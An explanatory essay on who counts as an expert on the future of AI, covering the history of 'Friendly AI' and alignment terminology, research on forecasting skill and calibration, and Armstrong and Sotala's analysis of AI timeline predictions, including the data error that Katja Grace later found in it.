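# Who counts as an expert on the future of AI, and how that expertise is assessed

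## What are AI experts, AI impact experts and Friendly AI experts?

Three groups speak as experts on the future of artificial intelligence (AI). AI researchers do technical work on AI systems. AI impact experts study when advanced AI may arrive and how it will affect the economy, politics and human survival. AI safety specialists work on how advanced AI could go wrong and how to prevent it. Writers in the early 2000s called that goal "Friendly AI", so older texts would call these specialists Friendly AI experts. Reporters and officials ask all three groups the same questions, though each group knows different things.

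People try to estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe this century. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. Some were generalist forecasters and others were domain experts, meaning people chosen for their knowledge of the subject and not for past accuracy. Everyone in the "concerned" camp was a domain expert. Whether that is a reason to side with them depends on which domain the question of AI catastrophe belongs to.

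### The parts of the question

Judging whether AI will cause a catastrophe requires several kinds of expertise, because the answer depends on when capable systems will arrive, how widely people will use them, what that use will do to society, and whether anyone can keep the systems safe.

The division between arrival, use and social effect follows *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy institute RAND. (Language models drafted most of its prose, and the human authors checked it.) The report distinguishes when a system with some capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it becomes part of widely used products and when it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. According to the report, AI researchers typically forecast when a capability will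 exist, while economists typically forecast economic transformation. A researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most kinds of work) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

The field's technical terms differ in the same way. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from surveys of AI researchers, means unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) ended the definition they gave respondents with "Think feasibility, not adoption." A date for HLMI is therefore only an estimate of when the technology becomes feasible. Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, so a date for it also depends on how AI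 is used and what effects it has.

Some invented numbers show how the parts combine. Suppose one person gives an 80% chance that highly capable systems arrive this century, 90% that people use them widely if they arrive, 20% that their makers lose control of them if so, and 25% that a loss of control ends in catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe by this route is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.036, or 3.6%. A second person gives the same figures for arrival and use but puts the other two at 60% and 75%, and gets 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.324, or about 32%. Their estimates of the risk differ ninefold even though they agree about AI progress, so more knowledge about AI progress would not settle their disagreement.

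(The chain describes only one route. Sarma and colleagues note that dangerous capabilities can matter before wide deployment, and a criminal could do great harm with a system that obeys perfectly. A full estimate would have to include those routes as well.)

| Part of the question | Whose knowledge bears on it | What those people may not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When will capable systems arrive? | AI researchers; analysts of computing power and investment | How funding, regulation and politics will develop |
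| How widely will people use them? | Economists, historians of technology, managers | What the next systems will be able to do |
| What will they do to society? | Economists, political scientists, security analysts | The same, and how the systems fail |
| Can anyone keep them safe? | AI safety specialists and other AI researchers | Whether companies and governments will adopt a remedy that works |

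### Who belongs to each group

AI researchers are the easiest to find because they publish, but different surveys of them sample somewhat different groups. Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, drew names from four AI-related categories of a preprint repository, so their broader sample included scientists from other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI. Three quarters of their respondents said their job mostly involved AI, and 32 people said it did not involve AI at all.

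What can such a person claim to know about the future? Grace and colleagues argue that familiarity with the technology and its past puts AI researchers in a good position to make educated guesses. But they add that their respondents "are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting" and may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that steer AI. The admission carries some weight given where it comes from. Their 2023 survey drew 2,778 respondents and was, to their knowledge, the largest of AI researchers up to then. (O'Donovan and colleagues, who analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024, think that theirs now holds that place.)

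O'Donovan and colleagues go further and criticize the earlier survey for treating researchers as people with "privileged access to relevant knowledge" about the future. They cite a finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. If that holds for AI, a survey that requires every respondent to give a probability may hide the doubt that researchers are best placed to report. This is a fair criticism of how researchers' answers are used, but it doesn't show that the answers contain no information. Grace and colleagues themselves offer them only as "one important piece of the puzzle".

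AI impact experts have no conference of their own whose attendees could be used as a list of the field's members. AI Impacts, a small research group that employs several of the people behind the Grace survey, studies what to believe about AI timelines, how much warning to expect before disruptive change, what human-level AI would do to the economy, and whether such systems would tend to pursue particular goals. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, has a background in philosophy, economics and human ecology, and two of her colleagues hold doctorates in physics. A labour economist who has never read their work may also be an AI impact expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel, which supplied the answers for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), combines AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and high-performing forecasters. This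 is a sensible way to cover all the parts of the question, but it means that "the experts" in a headline about the panel do not share a body of knowledge.

AI safety specialists study how a system might come to pursue something its makers did not intend, how the makers would notice, and what they could do about it. This work bears directly on whether anyone can keep advanced AI safe. People disagree about whether it gives the specialists knowledge that other AI researchers lack. It gives them no obvious advantage in predicting how fast hospitals or banks will adopt a new system.

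"AI impact expert" and "Friendly AI expert" are descriptions rather than recognised professions, and many people fit more than one label. Paul Christiano contributed to AI Impacts, worked at the AI company OpenAI and then started the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, so he fits both labels as well as "AI expert". When someone with such a mixed background gives a probability of disaster, it is useful to ask which part of their knowledge the number is based on.

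### From Friendly AI to alignment and AI safety

The oldest of the safety labels, "Friendly AI", goes back to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to the wiki page *Timeline of AI safety*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in July 2000, and its stated mission until 2006 was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

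Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The capitalised "Friendly" is a technical term for outward behaviour that a person would roughly call friendly, and it does not mean that designers should copy human friendship instincts into a machine. Because such a system might improve far past the human level, Yudkowsky ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since the safeguard would fail once the system outgrew it. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the system by force. Friendly AI specialists therefore focused on the design of the system's goals.

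Hibbard (2003) shared the institute's worry, but his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* accused it of a "fundamental error" in neglecting the political process. Yudkowsky had written that if anyone got Congress to regulate AI, he would expect the resulting rules to be "completely unworkable". Skill in designing goal systems does not qualify a person to make that forecast about legislatures, and Hibbard's 2002 book on super-intelligent machines did not qualify him to rebut it. The exchange is a small, early example of people moving from a question about safe design to one about society without any change in their credentials.

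The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. It had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, and the two organisations wanted to avoid confusion between their brands (MIRI, 2013). Researchers had also told the institute that they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". The new name suited a turn towards technical research.

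The term "Friendly AI" became less common soon afterwards. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces "AI alignment" to a longer phrase, "the value alignment problem", in a November 2014 essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Yudkowsky adopted the shorter term in 2015, and it spread in 2018 with a newsletter and an online forum that had it in their names. Another LessWrong page, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, also dates MIRI's first paper with "aligning" in its title to 2014. Both accounts are participants' reconstructions, partly from memory, and they agree on the year and on Russell's role. "AI safety" became more common over the same period, and the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in 2016.

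The experts changed along with the terms used for them. In 2003, a Friendly AI expert was someone in or near one small non-profit. By 2021, according to the same timeline, OpenAI had a safety programme, some of its former staff had founded Anthropic, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI was five years old. A safety specialist today may well be an AI researcher at a company that builds the systems in question, with more direct knowledge of them than anyone had in 2003 and also a financial stake in them.

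AI Impacts began in 2014, in the middle of this change. Its founders complained that public discussion of AI's consequences was "highly fragmented and of limited credibility", and they responded by collecting evidence and setting out the disagreements. From then on, people could specialise in the effects of AI without also trying to design a safe AI system.

### Two skills that no specialism guarantees

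Someone can know a subject well without being able to put accurate probabilities on events in it. A surgeon may understand an operation perfectly and still say "almost certain" about outcomes that occur seven times in ten. Judging arguments from outside one's field is a separate skill, and everyone who answers the question about catastrophe needs it. For example, Sarma and colleagues discuss the argument that AI may take decades to change the economy because, when American factories switched to electricity, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after initial adoption. On the other hand, companies can distribute software almost instantly, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. An economic historian can assess the claims about factories, and an AI researcher can say what the software is able to do. To decide whether the analogy holds, each also has to weigh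 evidence from the other's field.

This second skill is hard to measure. The accuracy of probabilities is easier to measure, provided that the questions resolve, meaning that someone settles them by a rule stated in advance once the outcome is known. "Will AI cause a catastrophe this century?" is hard to resolve because it needs a definition of catastrophe and a way to decide whether AI was the cause. Even with both, it can resolve before 2100 only if the answer is yes. Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasting platforms must replace "AGI" with concrete criteria, which are narrower and easier to meet, and that this probably makes the platforms' forecast dates earlier.

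For questions that resolve, a common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Question | Outcome | Ana | Ana's penalty | Ben | Ben's penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
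| Will an AI model pass a named test this year? | Yes (1) | 70% | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | 90% | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| Will a named country pass an AI law this year? | No (0) | 60% | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 | 90% | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| Will a named company double its revenue this year? | Yes (1) | 80% | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | 100% | (1 − 1)² = 0 |
| Average | | | 0.49 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.16 | | 0.82 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.27 |

Ana and Ben both leaned the right way on two questions and the wrong way on the law. Ana still scores much better because squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and Ben scores slightly worse than someone who answered 50% each time. But a ranking based on only three questions is weak evidence about either of them, because a single vote in parliament could have reversed it. If the law had passed, Ana's score would have been about 0.10 and Ben's about 0.01, and Ben would have looked like an excellent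 forecaster.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, and it is only one part of accuracy. If fifty of a hundred questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who says 50% for every question is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), but the forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Another forecaster says 90% for fifty of the questions, of which 45 turn out "yes", and 10% for the other fifty, of which 5 do. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.09, because the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones.

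A superforecaster is someone who has scored highly for accuracy in forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions that have since resolved. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which the pooled forecasts of skilled generalists matched or beat those of experts on well-specified questions, which is why studies of AI's future now often include superforecasters alongside AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues also caution that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events. Experts have no track record of predicting the arrival of AGI either.

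## Is the arrival of human-level AI something experts can predict?

Human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once, so an outsider has to judge an AI researcher's predicted date indirectly. One way is to look at other professions. Psychologists have compared jobs in which experienced people judge well with jobs in which they judge badly, and found that much of the difference comes from the task.

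### The tasks at which experts do well

Cognitive scientists tended to find impressive skill in the experts they studied, while decision researchers tended to find poor judgement. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) attributed the conflict to the fields each group had studied. Cognitive scientists had concentrated on static fields such as physics, and decision researchers on fields that deal with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology.

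Shanteau's review found real expertise in astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, livestock judges and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, because they were good at some parts of their work and bad at others. From these comparisons he drew ten features of tasks:

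| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
| --- | --- |
| What they judge stays the same | What they judge keeps changing |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour |
| Experts agree about what they are looking at | Experts disagree about it |
| The problem is fairly predictable | The problem is hard to predict |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| The task repeats | The task is unique |
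| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| Objective analysis is available | Only subjective analysis is available |
| They can split the problem into parts | They cannot split it |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

Seventeen years later, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein arrived at a shorter list in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors of intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under time pressure. They expected to disagree about experts but mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to contain valid cues and an adequate chance to learn those cues through practice and feedback.

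Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although they couldn't at first explain how. Stock traders don't meet the regularity condition, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would predict it. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling each patient's tongue but didn't wash his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the infection himself.

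Confident experts can't tell by introspection whether their intuition is skilled, because skilled and unskilled intuitions feel the same. But Kahneman and Klein were writing about answers that come to mind without explicit reasoning. A researcher who calculates a date for human-level AI from a model is reasoning explicitly, but usually still relies on intuition to choose the model's assumptions.

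The answer also depends on what "expert" means. Some researchers count people as experts if their colleagues nominate them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, require superior performance that the person can reproduce. Many people meet the first standard for expertise in AI, but no one can yet meet the second for predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

### Tetlock's political experts

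The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts on a task closer to AI forecasting and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Tschoegl and Armstrong's 2007 review of the book, he recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and by 2003 he had collected 82,361 forecasts from them. The questions covered subjects inside and outside each person's speciality.

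A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a country's economy growing by less than 1.75%, by 1.75% to 3.25%, or by more than 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among them. Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and for discrimination, his term for how well forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones.

Tetlock also compared the experts with several baselines. In *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*, Tetlock and Gardner describe one as a dart-throwing chimp, their metaphor for forecasting by chance. On a question with three possible outcomes, the chimp gives each a probability of one third. Other baselines were Berkeley undergraduates, well-informed non-experts, simple rules such as "the recent past will continue", and statistical models.

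The experts in Tetlock's study did about as well as random guessing. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that they barely beat it, while Tschoegl and Armstrong report that forecasters frequently did worse. Well-informed non-experts were about as accurate as the experts. Simple rules beat the experts, and the better statistical models beat them by a wide margin. Years of experience and working within one's own speciality made no noticeable difference to accuracy.

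The experts did far better than the undergraduates, which the popular summary that experts know nothing about the future leaves out. So knowledge improved accuracy, but only up to about the level of an attentive newspaper reader. Beyond that, more knowledge made people more confident without making them much more accurate.

Better and worse experts differed in their style of thinking. Tetlock called people who draw on many ideas "foxes" and people who interpret everything through one favourite theory "hedgehogs". Foxes forecast more accurately than hedgehogs, though less accurately than simple forecasting rules, and they changed their minds more readily. Tetlock calculated that, when an outcome surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%. Averaging the hedgehogs' forecasts cancelled out their extreme errors, and the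 average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected that the design was harsh on experts, and Collins thinks the objection has merit. Tetlock asked hard questions but offered only sensible answers, which ruled out absurd forecasts such as growth of a million per cent. Random guessing (the "chimp") therefore benefited from the knowledge that went into writing the options. This explains why the chimp did so well, but not why experts did worse than a rule that predicts the recent past will continue.

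Kahneman and Klein thought long-term forecasts fail because large-scale history is too complex to predict. They asked the reader to imagine the 20th century if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Their conclusion may be too sweeping. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, though not at predicting changes to national borders. So subject knowledge can help over 25 years on some questions. But specialists in nuclear proliferation can compare many countries and learn from several past cases, while there are no past cases of human-level AI to learn from.

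### Human-level AI, feature by feature

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, applied Shanteau's list to the task of predicting when human-level AI will arrive. (This is Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, not J. Scott Armstrong, the marketing professor who reviewed Tetlock's book.) They found one clearly favourable feature, that everybody expects and tolerates errors in such predictions. The other nine range from uncertain to bad.

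The methods, hardware and funding behind AI keep changing while experts try to forecast it. It is less clear whether they are judging things or behaviour, and Armstrong and Sotala left that question open. A computer is a thing, but the date when human-level AI arrives depends on what researchers, investors and governments do, so it seems more plausible that the experts are judging behaviour, which is harder to predict well.

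Experts also disagree about what "human-level AI" means. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (AI Impacts, 2015) gives the example of two researchers who answered the same interviewer. Pei Wang took "roughly as good as humans" to mean that a system processes information on roughly the same principles as a person, even if its abilities differ. Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when AI could perform around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people do. If they had answered a survey with no room for comments, its readers would have misunderstood at least one of them.

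How well experts can predict human-level AI depends on what is still needed to build it. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress that comes from hard work and money, from "insight", progress that requires a new idea. People forecast grind reasonably well. Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, is an example, since it averages the efforts of many engineers. Insight is harder to forecast. Luke Muehlhauser, writing for MIRI in 2013, tells a story about the mathematician David Hilbert, who ranked three unsolved problems in the early 1920s. Hilbert said that probably everyone in the room would live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and some would see Fermat's last theorem proved, but none would see a proof that √2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental. Another mathematician proved the last of these within a few years, Fermat's last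 theorem was proved in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis is still unproved.

In many published predictions, AI arrives when computers match some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. These predictions assume that steady work is enough to produce AI. Armstrong and Sotala accept such an argument only if the forecaster shows that no further insight is needed, and they found that forecasters often did not show this.

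Predicting when human-level AI will arrive is also a one-time task, so forecasters can't practice it, and they get no feedback until the event occurs. Armstrong and Sotala regard the lack of feedback as the most serious problem. Forecasters can reduce it by predicting intermediate steps, and since 2022 people have scored a fair number of forecasts about AI's performance on particular tests. Good scores on those forecasts are some evidence of skill, but they don't show how long the last stretch before human-level AI will be.

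The last three features (objective analysis, splitting the problem, and decision aids) are partly under the expert's control. A forecaster can measure the growth of computing power objectively, although whether a given amount will be enough remains a judgement. A forecaster can also estimate hardware, algorithms and funding separately and then combine the estimates in a model. This can help because a model applies an expert's rules more consistently than the expert does. In an experiment described by Kahneman and Klein, 29 clinicians used personality tests to classify 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic, and the experimenter fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the model was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. Armstrong and Sotala therefore recommend listening more to experts who present a model. Many of the predictions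 they read had none, and some were openly based on the predictor's feelings.

All of this is a reason to expect poor performance, but estimating how poor requires data. Shanteau's table doesn't weight the features it lists, and AI Impacts, which agrees that AI has several of the features linked to poor performance, hadn't investigated how strongly they affect accuracy.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

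Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, working for the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), searched the literature for predictions about AI and found 257 of them, the earliest from 1950. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

The dates came in different forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down, so "2030 to 2045" would become 2037. If someone gave the year by which AI was 50% likely, he used that year. For a collection of expert opinions, he used the median expert's date. Some predictions were for AI a little below human level or far above it. He left those dates unchanged because he reasoned that there were about as many of one kind as the other. He had to use his judgement for phrases such as "within thirty years", which can mean a range or an end date.

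This procedure makes the predictions comparable, but it discards most of what a careful forecaster said. Someone who thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2030 to 2130 gets the same entry as someone who is certain it will arrive in 2080.

The dates were all over the place, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. In a follow-up paper, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, put the standard deviation at 26 years, leaving out predictions beyond 2100. That number sets a floor on how wrong the predictions must be, whatever happens. Write d for a predicted date, m for the average of all the predicted dates, s for their standard deviation, and T for the date when AI really arrives. Then

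average of (d − T)² = s² + (m − T)².

The last term can't be negative, so the average squared error is at least s², and its square root, the typical error, is at least 26 years. The typical error would be 26 years even if the average prediction turned out to be exactly right. The calculation assumes that everyone was predicting the same event, but Wang and Nilsson show that this is doubtful. Part of the spread may come from disagreement about what "AI" means.

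Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular jokes about AI predictions. The first, the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The second joke is that AI is always about twenty years away. They found some support for this one, since 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) gave a date 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

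Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result comes from comparing 62 predictions by experts with 33 by non-experts. Experts put AI 16 to 25 years away in 21 of their predictions (34%), and non-experts did so in 13 of theirs (39%). Graphs of the two sets looked almost identical, and both looked much like a graph of 15 older predictions whose dates had passed without AI arriving. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there seemed to be "no such thing as an 'AI expert' for timeline predictions". If they were right, nobody would have reason to prefer an AI researcher's date to a journalist's.

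### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's finding about experts and non-experts was wrong, or at least the data didn't support it. Katja Grace of AI Impacts searched their public spreadsheet for a division between experts and non-experts and found none. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that they had apparently used a column recording how each prediction was reached. Its possible entries included "expert authority", "non-expert authority", "outside view", "causal model" and "philosophical argument". Exactly 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority", the same as the number of supposed experts, which left 33 others. Sotala thought this must be what had happened, and Armstrong agreed that the finding rested on an error.

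"Expert authority" seems to have meant either that an expert had relied on intuition and given no further reasons, or that a non-expert had relied on experts. The published comparison was therefore between two mixed groups: experts who gave no arguments plus non-experts who deferred to experts, and experts who gave arguments plus most of the non-experts.

Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec each appeared at least once as an "expert" and at least once as a "non-expert". Unsurprisingly, each person's predictions were similar in both groups, though these duplicates made up only a little over 10% of the data. Grace also noticed AI researchers among the "non-experts", including Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, and by her rough count about ten of the 95 entries were clearly misclassified. The labels partly matched real expertise, but not closely enough to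 support the conclusion.

Grace had no time to classify everyone afresh. Instead she used an edited version of the dataset that sorted people into researchers working on AGI, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. Armstrong worked out how far ahead each group's dates lay:

| Group | Dates 10 to 25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
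| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All groups together | 36% | 22% |

The groups look different now. AGI researchers give early dates and resemble futurists more than they resemble other AI researchers. The latest dates come from people who belong to none of these three groups.

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, and those sizes also reproduce the bottom row. If these sizes, which are inferred from the rounding, are correct, the 13% for everyone else is a single prediction.

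The same inferred sizes allow the comparison between experts and non-experts that Armstrong and Sotala had meant to make. Among the experts (AGI researchers and other AI researchers), 13 of 35 predictions (37%) lie 10 to 25 years ahead. Among the non-experts (futurists and everyone else), 8 of 23 (35%) do. Experts and non-experts may therefore be hard to tell apart on this measure, but the reason would be that each group mixes people who expect AI soon with people who expect it late, not that the two groups think alike.

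Differences in predicted dates don't show that anybody has special knowledge. AGI researchers might give early dates because they understand the problem better, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it. We can't tell which explanation is right from the predictions alone.

### What is left of the 2012 findings

The error doesn't affect the argument from Shanteau's features, which doesn't use the spreadsheet. It also doesn't affect the wide scatter of dates, which holds for the whole database however one divides it, or the evidence against the Maes-Garreau law.

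AI Impacts also accepts that there is weak evidence that predictions cluster at around twenty years ahead, but it sees little evidence that a bias causes this. The meaning of the cluster is therefore less certain than the joke suggests. People who have no idea when AI will come might well say "twenty years" in every decade. So might people who have sensible reasons for ignoring both the next few years and the distant future, because few of them would publish a date in either.

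The resemblance between newer predictions and failed ones is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it rests on 15 cases, most from before the "AI winter", the funding collapse of the 1980s and 1990s. AI Impacts reads it as a weak sign that new evidence has little effect on newer predictions.

The claim that there are no experts on AI timelines is no longer supported. The 2014 paper, published before Grace found the error, repeats the claim and reports a standard deviation of 26 years for experts' predicted dates and 27 years for non-experts'. Those figures presumably rely on the same misread column, which would make them unreliable.

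A single date from this literature is likely to be wrong by decades, according to the formula above. The average may still be informative, since individual errors can cancel, as they did for Tetlock's hedgehogs. AI Impacts similarly guesses that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but "still potentially fairly informative". That seems fair if the errors do cancel, but they won't if most of the people in the sample are biased in the same direction.

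### Optimists and early dates

AI Impacts identified two reasons to think that they do lean the same way. ("Optimism" in this literature means expecting AI early, and has nothing to do with expecting it to go well.)

People are more likely to spend their careers on a problem they think is nearly solvable, so a student who expects human-level AI in 15 years has a stronger reason to become an AGI researcher than one who expects it in 150. Experts may therefore give early dates even if their training taught them nothing about timing. AI Impacts judged that this selection effect makes the median predicted date in such a group around two decades earlier.

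Publication bias adds a smaller distortion. People are more likely to write and publish an article predicting AI in 20 years than one predicting it in 200, so a database of public statements will contain too many early dates compared with a survey that asks everybody. AI Impacts estimated this effect at less than a decade.

Both numbers are informed guesses. If AGI researchers' published predictions had a median of 2040, correcting for the two effects would move it to somewhere between 2060 and 2070. That is a big correction to base on guesses, and it assumes that the people who stayed out of the field are more accurate.

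Two older surveys suggest that the choice of respondents can affect forecasts, but they can't show by how much, because their questions also differed. Muehlhauser describes one taken at a 2011 conference on human-level machine intelligence. Five of the 35 participants expressed some degree of confidence that it would never come, and the other 30 gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of its arrival. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI, where many respondents were college students, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". The 2006 question was about simulating "every aspect of human intelligence", which some respondents may have taken to include consciousness.

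People inside a field don't always predict too early. In 1989 David Levy asked participants at the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion. Of the 43 answers that Muehlhauser reports, one named the correct year, 1997. Thirteen were too early, 28 were too late (11 of these named 2010 or later), and one was "never". Most participants underestimated computer chess even though they had chosen to work on it. Ray Kurzweil extrapolated two decades of steady improvement and got almost exactly the right year, which fits Tetlock's finding about simple rules. But this is only one success, and extrapolation requires a measure of progress. Chess programs have long had numerical ratings, while Muehlhauser knew of no comparable measure that would guarantee human-level AI once it reached a certain value.

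### A survey from 1973

If predictions of early dates are more likely to be published, a survey of ordinary researchers should give later dates. The computer scientist Donald Michie published such a survey in 1973. The most common answer to when computers would exhibit "intelligence at adult human level" was "more than 50 years".

Muehlhauser considered Michie's sample more representative than those of other surveys, and wrote in 2013 that its respondents would be right if AI didn't arrive by 2023. Armstrong and colleagues mention the same survey as a single data point suggesting that experts who volunteer predictions differ from the mainstream of their fields.

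The fifty years ended in 2023. Chatbots could by then write essays and computer programs, so the wording of the question matters more than it would have seemed to in 1973, but no system could do the whole range of mental work that an adult can. On the ordinary reading of the question, the people who chose "more than 50 years" were right. Michie's survey is a counterexample to the view that AI researchers always expect success within their own careers.

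It is harder to say whether the survey is an example of good forecasting. The answer "more than 50 years" covers both 2024 and the year 4000, so a person could choose it without any idea of the date. If human-level AI arrives in 2033, a respondent who chose that answer but expected a wait of 500 years would count as correct, while one who said "50 years" would count as wrong despite missing by only ten. The survey shows that many researchers avoided guessing much too early, but not that they could tell whether human-level AI was decades or centuries away.

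It is still a better test than most old forecasts allow, because its answer included a year that could be checked. In a later review for the funder Open Philanthropy, excerpted in *How feasible is long range forecasting*, Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasts were often too vague to judge and rarely included probabilities.

### Dartmouth and Dreyfus

The details of a single forecast are sometimes more useful than a count. Armstrong and colleagues examined five famous predictions about AI and assessed how reliable each would have looked at the time. Two of these predictions, taken together, make it harder to justify judging forecasters by their credentials.

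In 1955 four scientists proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, the event that gave artificial intelligence its name. They planned for ten men to spend two months in 1956 trying to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. The four scientists expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these goals.

Better-qualified people would be hard to find. Claude Shannon had founded information theory, Nathaniel Rochester had designed IBM's first mass-produced general-purpose computer, and John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky were mathematicians who had done relevant research. Several had built machines or programs, which gave them the direct feedback that Kahneman and Klein ask for. They also divided the problem into parts and acknowledged difficulties such as the inefficiency of exhaustive search. Their prediction meets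 the criteria on Shanteau's list about as well as any AI prediction does.

The Dartmouth organisers underestimated by decades how long the tasks in their proposal would take. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet completed any of them. Machines now use language fluently, but that took more than sixty years. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the organisers had succeeded with tasks only highly skilled people could do, such as complicated mathematics, and so had no reason to suspect that understanding an ordinary English sentence would be much harder for a machine. The organisers had real feedback, but from different tasks. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being skilled at some parts of a job and not others, and they think it is normal among experts.

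Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, wrote a paper for RAND in 1965 called *Alchemy and AI*, which compared the field to alchemy and ridiculed its claims. He observed that AI research kept repeating a cycle of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment, and predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too. He said that decent chess programs were a long way off, and argued that computers would struggle with ambiguous language and with context, which people handle without noticing.

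Armstrong and colleagues judge that Dreyfus was often right, and for the right reasons. The difficulties he identified were real, but he went too far in treating them as permanent. He wrote that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near", that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people would have to think about "non-digital automata". By 2014 digital computers could beat every human at chess and produce understandable translations of most texts.

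In 1965, there were good reasons to trust the computer scientists over Dreyfus. His one visible advantage was that he looked at how earlier claims in the field had turned out, which is close to the simple extrapolation that predicted more accurately than the experts Tetlock studied.

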